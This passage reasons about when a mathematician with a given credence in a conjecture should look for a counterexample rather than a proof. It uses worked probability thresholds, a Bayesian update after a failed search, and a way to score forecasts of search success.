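If s is 10% and t is 50%, the threshold is 83%. A mathematician with a credence of 80% should therefore look for a counterexample, even though they think the conjecture is probably true, because a year spent on a counterexample has a 10% chance of success and a year spent on a proof has an 8% chance. If a counterexample were worth half as much as a proof, the threshold would fall to 71% and they should look for a proof. Igor Pak's complaint that mathematicians put too little effort into refuting conjectures could therefore be right even if most of those conjectures are true.

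Someone else with the same 80% credence might think that s and t are equal, and would be right to look for a proof. A score for the credence alone can't distinguish the two people. To find out whose judgement is worth following, a scorer would also need each person's probability that a year of each kind of search will succeed. At the end of the year, the scorer can score the forecast for whichever search the person made, even if the conjecture is still open.

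The answer also changes as the work goes on. If the mathematician at 80% spends a year looking for a counterexample and finds none, their credence should rise to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 89%. That is above the threshold, so they should now look for a proof, unless the failure has also changed their estimates of s and t.
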